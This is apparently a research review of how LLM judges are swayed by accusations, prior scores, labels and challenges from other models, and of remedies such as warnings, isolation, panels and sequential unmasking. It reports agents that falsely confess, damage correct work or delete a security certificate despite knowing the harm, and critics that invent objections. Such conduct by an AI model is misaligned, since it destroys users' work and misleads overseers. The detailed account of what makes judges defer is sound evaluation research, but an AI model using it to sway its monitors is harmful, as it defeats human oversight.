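Unlike the expert in Brown and colleagues' cues, who never examined the work, a model that does examine it may find a flaw and give its reasons. Its objections therefore have some value as evidence, and the accused model may be able to reply.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The critic and proposer were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model. Hidden tests for the programs and answer grids for the puzzles showed whether the judge was right.

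Under the instructions for the programming task, the critic would lose if it missed an error or if it objected to an answer that the judge found correct, so it wasn't rewarded simply for finding fault. The judge's prompt called the other two participants "Proposer" and "Critic" without saying that they were models, and told the judge not to simply trust either. It also told the judge to reject a program only after finding a specific input on which the program failed. An accusation in a shared log usually has none of these safeguards.

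### How often the critic objected to correct answers

Critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8–1.7% of all puzzle cases and 3.0–10.7% of all programming cases. Among correct answers alone, the rates ranged from about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16% for Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest critic. The puzzle rates are based on only three invented objections, one by Gemini and two by Claude Opus 4.6.

In one programming case, the critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass. It concluded that the program printed −1 instead of the correct 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. In one of the puzzles, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. Elasky and colleagues suggest that invented objections are rarer in puzzles because a false rule has to fit several worked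 examples, whereas a false trace of a program looks plausible to anyone who isn't running it.

The larger Qwen critic, Qwen3.5-122B, objected to 73% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Qwen3.5-35B objected to 63% and 16%, respectively, a ratio of slightly less than 4 to 1, and a third of its objections were false. By Bayes' rule, an objection from either critic should lower a judge's confidence in the answer, but one from Qwen3.5-35B should lower it much less.

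(An objection counts as invented only if the answer key is right. When the team reviewed another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, an automated check found ambiguous instructions, faulty tests or other problems in 57% of its tasks. They left it out of the main experiments.)

### How judges responded

The published error counts limit how often judges could have accepted the invented objections. The Gemini judge rejected no correct answers in the full debates, so it can't have accepted the one invented objection it saw. The Claude judge rejected one correct answer, so it accepted at most one of the two invented objections it saw. Qwen3.5-35B invented about 106 objections, but its judge rejected only about 74 correct answers, so the judge must have dismissed at least 30% of those objections. The counts for the other two judges are consistent with almost any acceptance rate.

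The table shows how the critic's opening statement changed the judge's verdicts, compared with a judge that saw only the answer. The first model in each row was both proposer and critic, and the second was the judge.

| Models | Task | Correct answers the critic objected to | Change in approval of correct answers | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 1% | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
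| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 3% | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 5% | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 4% | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 16% | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

Correct answers did better with a critic in every row, whether slightly or by a lot, even though some of them now faced a false accusation. This is the best evidence for leaving a reviewer's statement in the prompt. However, the averages combine objections with endorsements. Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of correct answers when it judged alone, and most of its improvement probably came from a critic telling it that those answers were right. The correct answers that drew an objection may have done worse than they would have without a critic. A reviewer that writes only accusations would not provide these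 endorsements.

### When the critic improved accuracy

Elasky and colleagues mainly compared full debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own answer and there is no critic. They measured macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognizing correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Full debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 for both the Gemini models and the larger Qwen pair, and by 0.16 for the Claude models. It made almost no difference for the other two pairs.

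Their explanation is that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge working alone. Both judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion. GPT-OSS-20B verified the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This failure happens because the judge doesn't check, unlike over-trust, where a judge checks the facts and then defers anyway.

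In one example of a useful objection, a program written for a tree-building problem accepted some inputs for which no tree exists. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic argued that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge worked through a tree with three nodes, confirmed that the limit was wrong, and rejected the program.

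GPT-OSS-20B received an equally good warning and dismissed it. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, although the program printed 4, not 0 as the critic claimed. The judge produced a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish the explanation, especially as the critic's advantage and the judge's checking disappeared in the same two pairs. The rates of checking also come from Claude Opus's classification of the transcripts, and no human verified its labels.

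A critic can help much less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the advantage of debate over consultancy, which has no critic, fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The larger judge scored about the same in debates but much better in consultancy. For the smaller judge, a simpler prompt without the demands for skepticism and verification also halved the advantage, to 0.07, again because the judge improved in consultancy. So some of the original gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse when it had no critic.

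### Whether a reply helps the accused

The later speeches in the full debates, including the proposer's reply to the critic, rarely changed the verdicts of the three judges that benefited from a critic. Their verdicts after the full debate matched those after the opening statement alone in 94–99% of cases.

The further speeches had more effect on Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge. They changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all cases, but wrongful approvals rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The proposer's defense seems to have helped bad answers about as much as good ones, though the critic also spoke again, so the defense may not explain the whole change. In Wu's jury experiment, by contrast, a defendant's statement made most models slightly harsher.

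### The same objection in conversation and side by side

In the debates, the judge read the objection before giving a verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested models that had already given an answer. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects, then paired each model's answer with another model's reasoning for a different answer. The first model was right in about half the pairs, and the other model was right in the rest.

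The first model saw the other's full reasoning either as a user's next message in the same conversation or beside its own original answer in a new prompt, where it had to judge which was more accurate. Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter objections in conversation. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Form of the objection | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
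| Side by side, full reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| In conversation, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| In conversation, answer only, with a request to assess it | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models yielded more often in conversation than in the side-by-side comparison, though DeepSeek-V3's difference was small enough to be chance. The largest difference was in Llama-3.3-70B, which abandoned 80% of its correct answers in conversation and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini yielded more often in the side-by-side comparison.

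The models corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned fewer correct ones in the side-by-side format than in conversation. The gap between the two was 25 points side by side and 21 in conversation, so the models became only slightly better at telling good objections from bad ones. Most of the benefit came from changing their answers less.

The last row of the table is more worrying for a judge, because a flat statement of the answer, with no reasons, overturned far more correct answers than a full argument did. In the third row, the model also received only an answer, but it was asked to assess that answer alongside its own earlier analysis, and it abandoned a correct answer much less often. The models did respond to the quality of the objection's reasoning to some extent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a sample of 319 pairs, it tended to rate that reasoning higher in the pairs where the objection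 had succeeded.

These models were defending their own answers to questions, and the objection appeared to come from a user, although another model had written its reasoning. The objection therefore came later in the conversation and also carried a user's authority. An experiment on accusations would need to separate these two influences, for example by giving the judge the same message in a later turn but naming model B as its source.

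### Challenges after a verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* tests something closer to judging, because the model has to reconsider a verdict on other models' work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the same prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then sent challenges that expressed doubt, cited outside experts who disagreed, or gave reasons for preferring one answer.

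When the challenge supported the answer they had rejected, the judges reversed their verdicts 49% of the time. The rate was 74% for challenges that cited experts. For the 86 pairs with human preferences, the judges abandoned 45% of the verdicts that had matched the human preference and 54% of those that hadn't. Most of the original verdicts had matched, so 64% of the reversals were for the worse.

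In a second test, the researchers chose which answer each challenge would support without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges agreed with it. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges ended up choosing the answer the challenge supported about 2 percentage points less often than after a neutral request.

For the total to come out that way, slightly more of the changes must have gone against the challenge than with it, so judges often dropped a verdict right after reading a message that supported it. They may have treated any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake. But this result is hard to reconcile with the 49% reversal rate. If challenges to a verdict reversed it about half the time, the second test should have shown a clear shift towards the supported answers. The study therefore gives good evidence that a challenge can make a judge change its verdict,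 but weaker evidence that an accuser can determine what the new verdict will be.

Judges also sometimes returned to a verdict they had abandoned. In a series of three challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the first, which expressed doubt, 39% after the second, which appealed to experts, and 19% after the third, which made an argument about the answers themselves. The researchers wrote all the challenges from templates, so none came from a model that had examined the work and could adapt its argument to the judge's reasons.

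### When the judge blames the agent that reported the error

An accusation can also count against the accuser if the judge mixes up who said what. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in a team of three agents that planned trips. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, while the planner and the advisor had the right one. In some runs the agents received no messages from each other, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote.

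GPT-4o mini checked eight of the agents' messages from each run against six facts about the trip and flagged any statement that conflicted with them. Sharing messages raised the average proportion of flagged facts from 29% to 55%. Rodrigues has withdrawn the conclusion, in an earlier version of the paper, that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

For the new version, three judge models from different companies labeled each wrong value as either the agent's own claim or a report of what another source had said. A planner that writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona has mentioned a wrong city without adopting it. The original score combined the two kinds:

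change in wrong values mentioned = change in wrong values asserted + change in wrong values attributed to others

When messages were shared, the three terms were +0.200, −0.021 and +0.220. The small drop in asserted values could be due to chance. None of the 50 messages from the planner and the advisor asserted the wrong city, and 49 attributed it to another source. The original judge had mostly been counting correct reports of the booking agent's error as new errors.

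The rise was close to the largest possible from such reports. The planner and the advisor wrote five of the eight messages checked in each run, and the wrong city made two of the six facts wrong, the destination and the airport. If all five messages mentioned both, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. Their reports about these two facts raised it by 0.204.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The agents had instructions to point out discrepancies, but there were still more reports when messages were shared in later runs without those instructions. No human has checked the labels. In one set of new runs, sharing messages lowered the number of asserted errors if two Claude judges had to agree on each label, but raised it slightly if either judge's label was enough. Llama teammates adopted the wrong city in two of 40 messages.

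The bias can reverse a comparison between teams. In runs with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, sharing messages cut the share of facts they asserted wrongly from 16% to 2%, according to a judge running the same model, but the share they mentioned wrongly rose from 35% to 57%. A judge that counted mentions would have rated the team that did not share messages higher, even though its agents made more errors of their own.

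The same mistake could affect B when it reviews A's compression program. Suppose B writes, "A reports 4.1 seconds, but the log shows 9.6." A judge checking B's accuracy might find the false 4.1 in B's note and count it against B. Rodrigues recommends that judges label each value as asserted or attributed and report the two rates separately. This takes no more calls than the original method.

### Agents that accept false blame

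Sometimes the accused model makes the misleading statement itself. Mao and colleagues tested how agents respond when someone falsely blames them for a problem. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either completed some work correctly or took over work that was already correct. It then received a prewritten accusation. The files contained good reasons for keeping the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

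MiniMax-M2.7, the worst of the fourteen models, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one task, an account manager complained that a client's system was watching a different folder from the one the agent had set up. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the set-up because it had received no new facts, while GLM-5.2 reversed its work. Qwen-3.5-9B stated that a different folder was the standard location on the client's new platform, which it had no way to check.

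Some agents confessed but left the work intact, and others damaged the work without confessing. Stronger models often damaged their work even after finding the evidence that supported it. In the paper's opening example, an agent deleted a website's security certificate after recognizing that this would cut off secure connections and that no replacement was available.

Mao and colleagues didn't test whether these records would mislead a judge asked to assign blame. Their judge model had the evaluation specification for each task. It is an inference that a judge without the specification might be misled, but this could happen in two fairly direct ways.

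An accusation can influence the judge, C, by drawing a confession from the accused model. Suppose B falsely accuses A of inventing the timing result, and A replies, "You're right, I reported the wrong number." To C, this looks like independent confirmation from the model with the most reason to deny the charge. To know how much weight to give the confession, C would need to know how often A confesses when it is at fault and when it isn't. Suppose A confesses to 90% of its real faults and C starts with a 0.20 probability that A is at fault. If A confesses to only 5% of false accusations, the confession raises that probability to 0.82. If A confesses to half of them, the probability rises only to 0.31. Removing B's note wouldn't solve the problem, because A's confession repeats the charge, and a later summary might record it as an established fact.

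The accusation can also affect C's verdict by changing the program that C tests. If A responds by undoing its improvements, the program really will be slow, and C can run every check correctly and still wrongly conclude that B was right all along. To find the real cause, C would have to test the version from before B's accusation.

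## Instructions to disregard and other prompted remedies

A developer who leaves an accusation in the judge's prompt can add text about how to treat it. The simplest addition is a disregard instruction, which tells the judge to ignore or distrust an accusation or earlier verdict. Courts have long used such instructions, with partial success. The experiments below used an expert's note, earlier scores and labels, invented citations, and an incomplete record, but none used an accusation credited to another model.

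### Four remedies for a false note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their confident note from a domain expert as the cue.

- The warning was one line in the system prompt. It said that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- The checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the work only if it could do so for all of them.
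- The learned procedure was a set of checking rules drawn from the judge's past runs, such as rerunning the tests instead of believing a report that they passed.
- The audit was a second call, without tools, that overturned a FAIL verdict if it didn't cite a specific observed failure.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% |
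| Learned procedure | 8% | 13% |
| Audit of FAIL verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented more harmful flips than any other remedy. Brown and colleagues emphasize that it prevented even more helpful flips, which is true in percentage points (18 helpful against 13 harmful). But it prevented a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%), so the flips that remained were somewhat more likely to be corrections.

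How much the lost corrections matter depends on which kind they were, and the researchers didn't classify the ones that survived. In the wider experiment, about a third of corrections came from a decisive new check, and the rest from deference or a second look at the same evidence. If the warning had kept every correction based on a new check and removed the rest, the judge would still have corrected about 10% of its wrong verdicts, close to the 12% observed. Removing 60% of each kind would also leave 12%.

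The remaining 5% of harmful flips may be partly chance, since even the hedged remark flipped about 7% of Sonnet's correct verdicts.

The checklist probably did little because most of Sonnet's harmful flips were over-trust, which a reminder to look for evidence doesn't address.

The audit has a different weakness. In one research task, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia cast page and footnoted it but left out the link. The uncued judge accepted the footnote, while the cued judge failed the answer, partly because of the missing link. The missing link is a specific observed failure, so an auditor would probably let the cued judge's verdict stand. The audit also can't catch bad work that a judge passed because of a leniency cue.

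### Earlier scores and labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-4.1. The first was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which it described as tracking information. The second was to reason step by step and assess each criterion separately before giving a final score. For each version of the prompt, GPT-4.1 marked the same summary of relativity 100 times without an earlier score and 400 times with one.

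| Added instruction | Mean without an earlier score | Mean with one | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. The warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.82 to 4.04 when the prompt included an earlier score, but it raised the score by about as much when the prompt didn't include one. A developer who tested the warning only on prompts with an earlier score would have concluded that it removed about half of the effect.

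The warning changed how GPT-4.1 used the earlier score. With the plain prompt, a lower earlier score produced a lower new one. With the warning, an earlier 1.0 and an earlier 3.9 lowered the new score by practically the same amount. Step-by-step reasoning instead nearly doubled the influence of the earlier score's size. On the fitted line, an earlier 3.9 left the new score at about 4.5, while an earlier 1.0 brought it down to about 3.1. A judge might reasonably treat a genuine earlier assessment this way, but these scores were random.

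Step-by-step reasoning can help with other biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found it the best single strategy for three of five judges on LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons. The study covered biases such as a preference for a particular style, but not the effect of earlier verdicts.

The warning worked better in the compliance task. A false label had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy there from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the label. The share of correct verdicts that switched to the false label fell from 10.18% to 4.29%. The warning reduced the number of correct verdicts by four when there was no label and increased it by thirteen when there was a false one.

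Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy compared with the plain prompt, to 68.0% without the false label and 62.6% with it. When the judge reasoned this way, the label flipped 13.4% of correct verdicts. The label lowered accuracy by a different amount than it did under the plain prompt, but that difference could be due to chance.

When GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label, the warning and the instruction to reason step by step each doubled the share of the smaller model's 222 mistakes that it corrected, from 11.3% to 22.5%. Both instructions also increased corrections when there was no label, to 29.7% with the warning and 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The label therefore still reduced corrections by about 7 percentage points with the warning and 14 with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 10 with neither instruction.

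In both tests, every label shown to the judge was wrong, so the judge could never lose a correct answer by ignoring it. The tests therefore measure the benefit of the warning but not its main drawback, which is that the judge may also ignore correct labels. In the actual system, the smaller model's label was right about half the time.

### Why the results differ

On verdicts that are either right or wrong, the two studies had roughly similar results, with warnings removing 72% and 58% of the harmful flips. The result for the relativity summary conflicts with these, because the warning did not reduce the shift.

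Brown and colleagues' experiment differs from the summary test in model, task and wording, and no experiment varied these separately. Brown and colleagues also gave the judge a reason for distrust, warning that an earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial. Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge only that the metadata was irrelevant, and a score kept for tracking could still be accurate. Mock jurors, too, disregarded a wiretap more consistently when the reason given was that it was unreliable.

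Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same warning and the same model for the messages and the summary, so neither wording nor model can explain why the warning worked only on the messages. The task is a more likely explanation. The score for a competent summary is largely a matter of taste, so the judge has little basis for resisting a half-point shift. When a message contains prohibited content, the judge can point to that content, and an agentic judge can go further and count the rows in a database. The summary test also used only one text, which may have been unusual.

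The controls differ as well. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how each instruction affected verdicts when there was no cue. Brown and colleagues report flip rates before and after each remedy, but not whether the remedy changed uncued verdicts. If their warning made Sonnet more lenient or stricter in general, the flip rates could partly reflect that change.

Telling a judge to avoid a bias can make the bias worse. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests in which judges chose between two answers and tended to favor the second. When the answers were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased that tendency by more than 5 percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels.

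### A warning about a specific defect

A warning can also describe what is wrong with a source. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one. The researchers removed sentences saying that the newer document replaced the cited one, so the judge had to infer it.

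In some runs the prompt also contained a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". A false "in force" entry is closer to a leniency cue than to an accusation, because it makes a faulty answer look correct. One version of the prompt added a true warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

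The test also included 48 answers citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record correctly listed these documents as in force, so calling one of them replaced was a false alarm.

| Judge | Faults caught (of 24): texts only | With record | With record and warning | False alarms (of 48): texts only | With record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
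| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The warning restored nearly all the catches that Gemini and GPT-5.5 had lost because of the record. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, and its recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered only a few catches.

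The false alarms returned too. As Shah and colleagues point out, a judge that weighed the record against the texts would have no reason to flag more updates after learning that the record might omit replacements. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of combining the two sources. The warning led GPT-5.5 to once again catch 58% of the missing replacements, but also to once again wrongly flag 17% of the updates. If both errors are equally bad, the warning helps on balance when there are fewer than 3.5 such updates for every missing replacement.

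Changing the record's apparent source had a similar effect. When the researchers presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, GPT-5.5 caught all 24 faults, Gemini caught 18, Claude caught 17 and Gemma caught 2. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" helped the models catch few or none of the faults they had missed. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit of a warning by labeling model B's accusation as an unverified claim from another model, although nobody has tested that here.

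The judge may also need a way to report a disagreement. In a later exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, most of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges used the option three times or fewer.

### When a warning improves accuracy

Whether a warning raises accuracy depends on how often the judge would have been right without the cue. In Brown and colleagues' trial, the warning saved 13 of every 100 verdicts that Sonnet had got right and lost 18 corrections for every 100 it had got wrong. If *a* is the judge's uncued accuracy, written as a fraction, then:

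change in accuracy = 13*a* − 18(1 − *a*) = 31*a* − 18 percentage points

The change is zero when *a* is 18/31, or about 58%. At Sonnet's uncued accuracy in the main experiment, 74.7%, the warning would produce a net gain of about 5 points. Ranking the other remedies by this calculation gives a different order from ranking them by harmful flip rate.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts saved, per 100 | Corrections lost, per 100 wrong verdicts | Break-even accuracy | Net change at 74.7% |
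|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13 | 18 | 58% | +5.2 points |
| Learned procedure | 10 | 17 | 63% | +3.2 points |
| Audit of FAIL verdicts | 2 | 1 | 33% | +1.2 points |
| Checklist | 2 | 11 | 85% | −1.3 points |

The checklist prevented some harmful flips but would still have made Sonnet less accurate overall. The audit's small gain is uncertain because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

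The warning's gain is also uncertain. In the main experiment, the cue flipped 11% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 33% of its wrong ones, compared with 18% and 30% in the trial of remedies. If the warning had prevented the same proportions of harmful and helpful flips in the main experiment as in the trial, it would have saved about 56 of the 78 correct verdicts that the cue flipped and lost about 49 of the 81 corrections. Across 978 items, that is a net gain of less than one percentage point.

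These calculations assume that the cue always opposes the judge's verdict, as Brown and colleagues arranged. A real accuser sometimes agrees with the judge. When they disagree about a pass-or-fail verdict, one of them must be wrong. On the trial's figures, the warning raises accuracy only if the accuser is wrong in more than 58% of those disagreements.

Suppose model C would pass 100 reports that model B has accused, and half of them are in fact faulty. The warning would save 13% of the 50 sound reports, or 6.5 on average, and lose 18% of the 50 possible corrections, or 9. C would be better off without it. If only 20 of the reports were faulty, the warning would save 10.4 and lose 3.6. A developer could check a sample of such reports to find out which case applies. (This treats accusations and praise as equally influential, which was roughly true of Sonnet.)

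If B is right with probability *q*, regardless of whether C is right, and B's agreement never changes a verdict, the warning helps when:

13*a*(1 − *q*) > 18(1 − *a*)*q*

For a judge that is right 74.7% of the time, this holds until B's accuracy reaches about 68%. The limit rises to 87% for a judge that is right 90% of the time and falls to 42% for one that is right half the time. A general instruction to distrust reviews therefore does the most harm when the judge is weak and the reviewer is strong.

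These break-even points count both kinds of error equally. Someone who considers it much worse to condemn sound work than to pass faulty work could reasonably accept a warning that lowers accuracy. Brown and colleagues would prefer a remedy that avoids this trade-off by getting the judge to credit an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirms it, but none of their four remedies achieved that.

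### Remedies written for a known cue

Brown and colleagues call their results an optimistic bound because they wrote both the warning and the learned procedure knowing that the cue would appeal to authority. One rule in the learned procedure is that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence, which is almost exactly the claim in the false note, although their appendix describes the procedure as naming no specific cue. Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning likewise listed the fields their experiment had added to the prompt. A real accusation might appear as a comment in the code or a complaint in a shared log, and the judge might not recognize it as the kind of statement it should distrust.

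*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much this knowledge helps. In one of its benchmarks, wrong answers came with invented academic citations. A warning that named this bias raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. When Claude instead gave its verdict and then critiqued it for the same bias, accuracy reached only 84.4%. The warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 original errors, and the critique fixed 28. In the critiques, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fabricated but still called the verdict unbiased. This fits the weak result of Brown and colleagues' audit, which also tried to repair a verdict after the judge had reached it.

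Yin and colleagues then replaced the named bias in the critique with "any systematic bias". Accuracy with invented citations fell to 80.8%, only 2 points higher than with no critique. In a second benchmark, where the prompt reported a majority opinion, the named critique raised accuracy from 95.4% to 97.4%, and the general one left it at 95.4%. The paper concludes that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one, which is true of some of the seven biases tested but less so of these two, which most resemble an accusation. As in the compliance task, following the citation was always a mistake, so distrusting it could not make a judge less accurate.

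A remedy can also work only on the examples used to develop it. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting false notes about code to a model. Their best instruction, to treat assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the original functions, but the improvement did not replicate on new ones.

A more successful remedy was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call, then show it which notes the check had refuted when it gave its verdict. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance.

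## Keeping the accusation out of the verdict

All the instructions described so far leave the accusation where the judge can read it. Isolation means keeping it out of the call that produces the verdict. A developer can do this in several ways, but most of them also remove something useful.

### A fresh call without the accusation

The simplest procedure is to start a new conversation and give model C the task, model A's work, the rubric and any tools, but not model B's note or any message that repeats it. An agentic judge also needs a copy of the workspace without the note, because it might otherwise find the note with its tools.

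No study has tested this as a remedy, but every experiment with an uncued run has in effect measured it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a fresh call would give each judge's uncued accuracy. The table compares this with the judge's accuracy when a note always contradicted its verdict. The last column applies the earlier break-even calculation to all four judges, under the same assumptions.

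| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note | Reviewer accuracy above which the note helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 62.3% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 62.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 67.8% | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 49% |

If a reviewer is right 60% of the time, hiding its notes would help GPT-OSS and Opus, but Qwen and Sonnet would be more accurate if they saw the notes.

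Whether isolation helps a judge also depends on the task. When Sonnet judged file-organizing work, the note raised its accuracy from 75% to 86%, because Sonnet corrected 24 of its 32 wrong verdicts and reversed only 10 of its 97 correct ones. When it judged command-line work, the note lowered its accuracy from 67% to 55%, and Sonnet corrected none of its 37 wrong verdicts.

Kapetanovic and colleagues say the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant metadata where the workflow allows it. But in their compliance data, GPT-4.1 chose the smaller model's wrong label for about two thirds of the mislabeled messages even when it couldn't see that label. So a fresh call without B's note removes B's influence on C, but if C still agrees with B, both may have made the same mistake.

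### What the judge still needs to see

B's note may contain the only copy of some evidence in C's prompt. If C cannot access the timing log, deleting the note also deletes the quotation from line 12.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured what judges miss when they lack the material an answer depends on. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

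Using a more expensive judge did not solve the problem. The researchers tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that checks claims against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

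The judge may not need all of the source. In another of their tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it found. A developer could therefore replace B's note with part of the log. But if C sees only the lines that B quoted, B still controls what C can find out. For example, if line 12 records the run before A's change, C would need the surrounding lines to discover this. Kumar and colleagues selected the text closest to the claims being assessed, so a developer following their method would choose log lines by their relevance to A's report, not to B's accusation.

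Withholding too much can damage the work as well as the verdict, if A revises its work in response to C. In an instruction-following test, a system's first answers met 84% of the constraints, but only 70% after it revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the task. When the researchers told the system to revise without advice, it met 87%. No sensible form of isolation would hide the whole task from the judge, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage.

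None of these tests withheld an accusation. They show the harm from removing evidence, which a developer can avoid by separating B's evidence from B's accusation before deleting anything.

### A panel of judges

A developer can also ask several judges to decide separately and take the majority verdict. This protects against an accusation only if some of the judges don't see it. Brown and colleagues used the majority of three runs for each verdict, but all three runs included the same note.

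Voting mainly removes random errors. If a note independently flips each of three judges' verdicts 30% of the time, it flips the majority verdict 22% of the time. At 60% per judge, it flips the majority verdict 65% of the time, so voting makes the problem worse. Judges built on similar models may also make the same mistakes, and then a panel gives little more protection than a single judge.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested a panel on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which the evidence sometimes supports and refutes the same claim. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". A panel of three wrongly took a side on 28 (18.7%) of the 150 claims the dataset labels as conflicting. Four individual judges did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of such claims, but they were tested in a separate run, so the results don't establish how much voting helped.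 Xu also warns that a majority vote reinforces any bias the panel's members share.

A mixed panel might be more useful. If two judges read B's note and two don't, a difference between the pairs suggests that the note changed the result. But the panel takes four calls, and each pair is small enough to differ by chance.

### A verdict recorded before the accusation

Forensic scientists have a procedure called sequential unmasking, in which examiners record their findings before they see information about the case. A DNA examiner, for example, records what the crime-scene sample contains before seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner can still use the later information, but the record shows what the sample alone supported.

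An equivalent procedure for an LLM judge would have three steps:

1. C assesses A's work without B's note and saves its verdict and reasons.
2. A new call receives the saved verdict, B's note and the original evidence, and checks whether B has found something that C missed.
3. The system stores both verdicts and changes the result only if the new call cites evidence for the change.

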